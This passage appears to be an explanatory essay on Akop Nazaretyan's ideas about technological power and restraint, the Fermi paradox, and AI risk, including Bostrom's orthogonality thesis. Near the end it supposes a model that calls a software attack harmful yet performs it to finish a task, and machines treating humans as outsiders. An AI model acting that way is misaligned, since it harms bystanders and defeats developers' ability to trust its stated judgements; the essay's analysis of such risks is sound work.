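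Nazaretyan feared that the limits of psychology might be tighter than those of physics. Engineers can often get round an obstacle by seeing the problem in a new way, but the need for an enemy may be built into the brain, along with a need for fear and hatred. People seek out these feelings when life has been calm too long. Ritual, art, sport and computer games satisfy the need for a while, he wrote, but then people get bored and want the real thing. If these needs are built in, human beings might never gain enough control over themselves, even as their power over matter keeps growing.

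This is a guess about the brain, and there is evidence against it. Marilynn Brewer, a social psychologist, argued in 1999 that people usually favour their own group out of attachment to it, and that hostility to outsiders has separate causes. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign that ended smallpox in the 1970s, and nobody who worked on it had to give up a country or a faith. If Brewer is right, Nazaretyan's test is harder than it needs to be, because people could stay attached to their own groups as long as they stopped hating others, which is difficult enough.

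Nazaretyan himself partly accepted this in the 2016 article, where he wanted Russians to take pride in a mission to steady the world. He quoted the 19th-century writer Vladimir Odoyevsky, who still gave country a place when he advised people to ask how any event might be useful first to humanity, then to their country, then to family and friends, and last to themselves.

Nazaretyan's practical proposal, set out for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, was an education programme. An international network of clubs and public universities would teach three subjects: Megahistory, the history of technology and restraint, and the possible futures of the planet. Teachers would adapt the lessons to local cultures and religions. They would also tell ambitious young politicians that the first to campaign on humanity's common future could win support around the world. He expected to need half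 a year to organise the programme and another year before the full campaign.

The plan is modest for what he expected it to achieve. He offered no evidence that such a course changes how people behave in a crisis, and he admitted that most people had never been very ready to adopt such ideas. His own best example also suggests that restraint comes from other sources, since the nuclear powers learned it through fear, treaties and years of bargaining, and hardly any of the people involved had studied the history of the universe.

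### Restraint without a halt to technology

Although the danger lies in T outrunning R, Nazaretyan opposed holding T back. He wanted people to show restraint in how they use their tools, and he thought they would need more powerful tools.

Nazaretyan's main reason was that no great crisis between society and nature had ever ended with a return to nature. Farming had rescued the hunters, and industry later eased the limits of farming. He also expected new technology to deal with shortages of energy and other resources, and he thought humanity would die out without genetic engineering. His second formula gives another reason, which is that a society becomes more vulnerable to droughts, epidemics and asteroids when it gives up technology.

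These are good arguments against stopping for ever, but not against going more slowly, which his own ratio supports. In the toy example, if power doubles and regulation improves by half every 20 years, stability falls to 0.75 after 20 years and to 0.56 after 40. If power takes 40 years to double and regulation improves as before, stability rises to about 1.06 after 20 years and 1.13 after 40. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies took a similar view in July 2026, when their open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

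The calculation assumes that the pace at which regulation improves doesn't depend on technology. Nazaretyan's history gives some reason to doubt this. In his account, people adjusted to firearms and the bomb after these had frightened or hurt them. If restraint comes only from such shocks, slowing technology would mostly slow the learning too. But the nuclear case also shows that people can learn from a disaster they have only imagined, and extra time helps with that kind of learning.

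## What would the new phase of intelligence be, and where does AI come in?

Nazaretyan thought that if people learned enough restraint to survive, physics would set no limit to what they or their successors could do afterwards. Mind would begin to act on the scale of stars and galaxies. He gave few details. In 2013 he wrote that describing this outcome takes an almost "schizophrenic" freedom of imagination, and he compared it to Europeans' failed attempts to explain farming to hunter-gatherers. He also wrote that today's mothers might be giving birth to "potential gods" with some form of immortality, or to a generation of suicides.

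In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the power they use, which gives an idea of what "cosmic" might mean. A type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a type III civilization uses that of its galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to match the Sun's output, so the middle of this century could at most be the start of a cosmic phase.

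### From invention to the cosmos

Earth has existed for about a third of the age of the universe, and Nazaretyan pointed out that in this time mind had grown from nothing into a major geological force. He used the psychology of problem-solving to argue that it could go much further. A problem often looks insoluble because people treat some feature of the situation as fixed, but in a wider model that feature becomes something they can change. He wrote that engineers had solved hundreds of "impossible" problems this way without breaking the laws that had seemed to forbid a solution. He concluded that control over matter and energy is potentially unlimited.

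Microscopes are a good example of what he meant. In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate two points less than about half a wavelength apart, or roughly 200 nanometres. This assumes that both points shine at once. Stefan Hell and others later got much sharper pictures, without changing how light behaves, by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times. This work won a Nobel Prize in 2014.

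But a wider model can also rule out things that a narrower one allowed. In Newton's physics, a rocket with enough fuel could go as fast as its builders liked. Einstein's physics is more accurate and covers more cases, and in it nothing can go faster than light. Nazaretyan's solved problems are also a biased sample, because they leave out the ones that nobody solved, such as building a perpetual motion machine. The psychology of invention gives good reason to doubt people who say that something is impossible, but it doesn't show that everything is possible.

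The expansion of the universe probably limits how far intelligence can spread. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that this expansion is speeding up. If that continues, according to a 2021 calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, anything leaving Earth today could reach at most about 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, though that still amounts to billions of galaxies.

Nazaretyan believed that physicists were coming to share his view, and cited David Deutsch, Martin Rees, Paul Davies, Lee Smolin and Michio Kaku. For him, Steven Weinberg represented the older view, that human life is a by-product of matter. According to Nazaretyan, Weinberg thought that only awareness of the inevitable end gave the farce of human life a touch of tragedy. Weinberg actually credited the effort to understand the universe with this.

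Deutsch gives Nazaretyan the strongest support. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argued that nobody can predict the distant future of the Sun without knowing what intelligent life will do to it. But he thinks knowledge can achieve anything within the limits set by the laws of physics, not that it has no limits. Smolin's theory fits less well because its universes reproduce through black holes without any mind being involved. The mathematician Louis Crane, who had worked with Smolin, added the idea that civilizations make black holes on purpose.

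The idea was also older in the West than Nazaretyan thought. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson answered Weinberg's pessimism with calculations of how life might survive indefinitely in an expanding universe, though the 1998 discovery that the expansion is accelerating has made his hopes harder to sustain.

In his 1991 book, Nazaretyan concluded only that nobody could rule out intelligent control on the largest scale. That is reasonable, and it's all he needed to call a cosmic phase possible. In his later papers he goes well beyond it, describing control as "potentially unlimited".

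He also argued that evolution could produce greater complexity only if a mind deliberately guided it. He regarded the human brain as the most complex thing that unguided evolution could produce, and he thought the curve of shrinking intervals showed that the unguided era was ending. This argument depends on the curve, so it has all the curve's weaknesses. Even if the acceleration stops, unguided evolution could continue more slowly.

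### Selection among planets

Nazaretyan called the contest between civilizations universal natural selection. Every civilization with advanced technology has to keep its restraint in step with its power, as societies on Earth did. Those that succeed can move on to the cosmic stage. In 2018 he called the others evolution's "waste products". He expected very few to succeed, perhaps only one. He thought another civilization would take over the cosmic role if humanity destroyed itself.

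This works more like a sieve than like natural selection in Darwin's sense, which requires offspring that inherit what helped their parents survive. When a society on Earth collapsed, its neighbours could take over its land and learn from its mistakes. Others can learn from a civilization that dies out on a distant planet only if they find its remains. Each civilization would therefore face the test with only its own experience, and civilizations would not get better at it over time.

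Nazaretyan also considered the darker possibility that no civilization passes. If every mind needs an enemy, every civilization will sooner or later turn its technology on itself. Minds would have the physical means to reshape the universe but would never live long enough to use them. He thought this would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

### Why is the sky silent?

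In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and by most estimates a civilization could settle it in around ten million years. The galaxy is about a thousand times older than that, so a single early civilization could have spread everywhere in it by now. Astronomers have also looked for type III civilizations in about 100,000 other galaxies and found none that uses more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight.

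The economist Robin Hanson suggested that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely hard, and he called it the Great Filter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) gives the origin of life as an example of a filter in our past, and technological self-destruction as one that may still be ahead. Humanity has been lucky if the filter is behind us, but our prospects may be grim if it is ahead, as Nazaretyan thought.

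Self-destruction can explain the silence only if almost every civilization destroys itself. If a million civilizations arose in the galaxy and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make this objection in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, and add that such explanations assume knowledge of alien motives when we know too little about our own. The second criticism also applies to Nazaretyan, who traced the need for fear and hatred to the limbic system, a set of brain structures that evolved on Earth. His law of balance is more general, since any creature with weapons and rivals needs some restraint, but it doesn't imply that almost all civilizations destroy themselves.

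Sandberg and his colleagues offered the simpler explanation that we may well be alone. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of habitable planets with life, and by the average lifetime of a civilization. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anybody knows.

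Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the galaxy holds 200 other civilizations and a 50 per cent chance that it holds none. The average is 100, which makes an otherwise empty galaxy seem astonishing, although its probability is one half. Sandberg and colleagues replaced single guesses with ranges and got a similar result. Their model gave an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but also a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it. Taking into account the lack of any sign of other civilizations raised that chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent. The low figure comes from finding no signals around a thousand nearby stars, and the high one from the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

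Most of the uncertainty in the model concerns the origin of life, so the silence of the sky mainly suggests that life is rare. The silence lowers the estimated typical lifetime of a civilization by about half at most, so it is very weak evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. This result depends on a judgement about how ignorant we are, since nobody has measured how often life begins. If biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten, the silence could become worse news for our future.

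Nazaretyan had in effect already narrowed down where the filter could be by assuming that meteorites spread life across the galaxy. If they do, the rarity of life can't explain the silence, and the filter must be a later step. It could still be the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence, both of which are behind us. But if his assumption was right, he had more reason than most to worry about what lies ahead.

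Other explanations do not require an empty galaxy. Civilizations may be deliberately hiding from us, an idea John Ball named the zoo hypothesis in 1973. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) treats this as the most plausible answer if civilizations have been common, and argues that the only other viable answer is that they have not been. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology may level off before anyone can build things visible across the galaxy, which would contradict Nazaretyan's claim of unlimited control.

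*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers the explanation closest to Nazaretyan's own. It proposes that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilization, so none expands long enough to fill a galaxy. Civilizations that grow slowly or not at all could survive, and we might not notice them. Such a civilization could have all the restraint Nazaretyan asked for and still never take up a cosmic role.

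### The end of the "biological" human

Nazaretyan expected the history of the "biological" human to end this century in every scenario. On the good path, people would merge with machines. He hoped this would solve the problem of harmful mutations and help with restraint. He thought people crave enemies after a long calm because the brain cells that produce fear and anger become easier to set off when they are rarely active. A mind that depended less on those cells might keep peaceful purposes longer.

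By 2017 he was less confident, and suspected that a joint human-machine mind might need an enemy too. This undermines much of his case that the merger would be a cure. Merging a frightened or angry person with a machine doesn't remove the fear or anger, and it may give that person more power to act on it.

"In every scenario" is also too strong, because Nazaretyan himself described a slow slide back to medieval conditions that could last for millennia, and the people living through it would be as biological as their ancestors. The more than a million people who hear through cochlear implants, which send electrical signals straight to the auditory nerve, are still biological too. The most capable AI has developed outside the body, in data centres. This matters for his views on hostile AI, because he was thinking largely of minds that grow out of human ones.

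### Why he did not expect a war with machines

Nazaretyan found stories of war between people and "cyborgs" exciting but implausible. He thought they rested on false contrasts between natural and artificial minds and between intelligence and morality.

Nazaretyan argued that the human mind is already artificial. Language and culture shape even simple sensations, and words can turn an unpleasant feeling into a pleasant one. Only the biological material and a few basic needs are natural. Replacing some of that material should therefore change the mind less than people fear.

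Today's language models partly support his view, because they learn a good deal of human culture from enormous amounts of human writing. But that writing contains cruelty and deceit as well as kindness. The few basic needs he set aside may also matter a great deal. People depend on one another because they need food, company and sleep, and because they care about their children. A machine can learn to write about these needs without having any of them.

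On the second contrast, he followed Socrates and Confucius, who in his reading held that intelligence and morality belong together. He believed history supported this. Societies whose practical intelligence outran their moral intelligence had repeatedly met with disaster, and the survivors carried the lessons with them. He saw no reason why those lessons should be lost when intelligence moved from brains to machines, since a powerful mind without restraint would destroy itself.

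This is little comfort to anyone nearby, because in Nazaretyan's own account of history, selection removes reckless societies only after they have ruined their land or killed their neighbours. Selection also needs many attempts, so that some succeed while others fail. If a single AI system had power over the whole world, there might be no further attempts after its first serious mistake.

Selection also favours whatever keeps the mind alive, which need not include kindness to others. Nazaretyan thought humans had become far less likely to kill one another over thousands of years. During the same period, they wiped out many other species. A society of machines could be just as peaceful among its own members and still treat people as people have treated wild animals. Under his theory of common enemies, humans would probably be the outsiders.

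### Can a mind be brilliant and reckless?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took nearly the opposite view of intelligence and morality. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a superhuman machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach. It could understand that people object to being in its way and still have no reason to care.

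Nazaretyan knew something about this debate. In 2014 he reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on superhuman AI, for *Minds and Machines*, the journal that had published Bostrom's paper two years earlier.

Nazaretyan and Bostrom partly meant different things by intelligence. Nazaretyan included moral self-control in it, so he could say that a ruthless machine was not fully intelligent, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous. His law also depends on skill sometimes growing faster than restraint, since otherwise no society would ever have ruined itself. So he had already accepted much of what Bostrom claimed, at least over a short period. They disagreed about the long run, in which Nazaretyan expected the reckless to disappear.

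Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. A paper with the working title *Arguing orthogonality published form* tries to partly address this by defending a narrower version. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. Even if both claims are true, a machine that learned from human culture might be much more likely to have some goals than others, and Nazaretyan could still hope for that.

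He would have a stronger reply if moral truths motivated anyone who understood them, as Socrates thought. *The domain of orthogonality* uses this idea to argue that many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Philosophers have long disputed whether such truths exist, but people can now test whether an AI that recognises an act as harmful will refrain from it.

A model might call an attack on a stranger's software harmful when asked about it, but carry out the same attack when this helps it finish a task. A follower of Socrates could answer that the model didn't truly know the attack was wrong, or it would not have attacked. But if acting well is the only proof of moral knowledge, nobody can use that knowledge to predict how a machine will act. The model's developers would have to check how it acts as well as how it answers questions.

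### Fear of AI

Nazaretyan thought that human fear of AI might be a greater danger than AI itself. In 2018 he wrote that a danger grows when people ignore it, and also when they feel doomed and helpless, which he called "the rabbit's attitude". Panic could certainly lead governments to act foolishly, but he also believed that a timely warning can keep a prediction from coming true. He gave the public debates about nuclear war and pollution some of the credit for getting the world safely through the 20th century. In 2023 similar worries about AI led Britain to set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.
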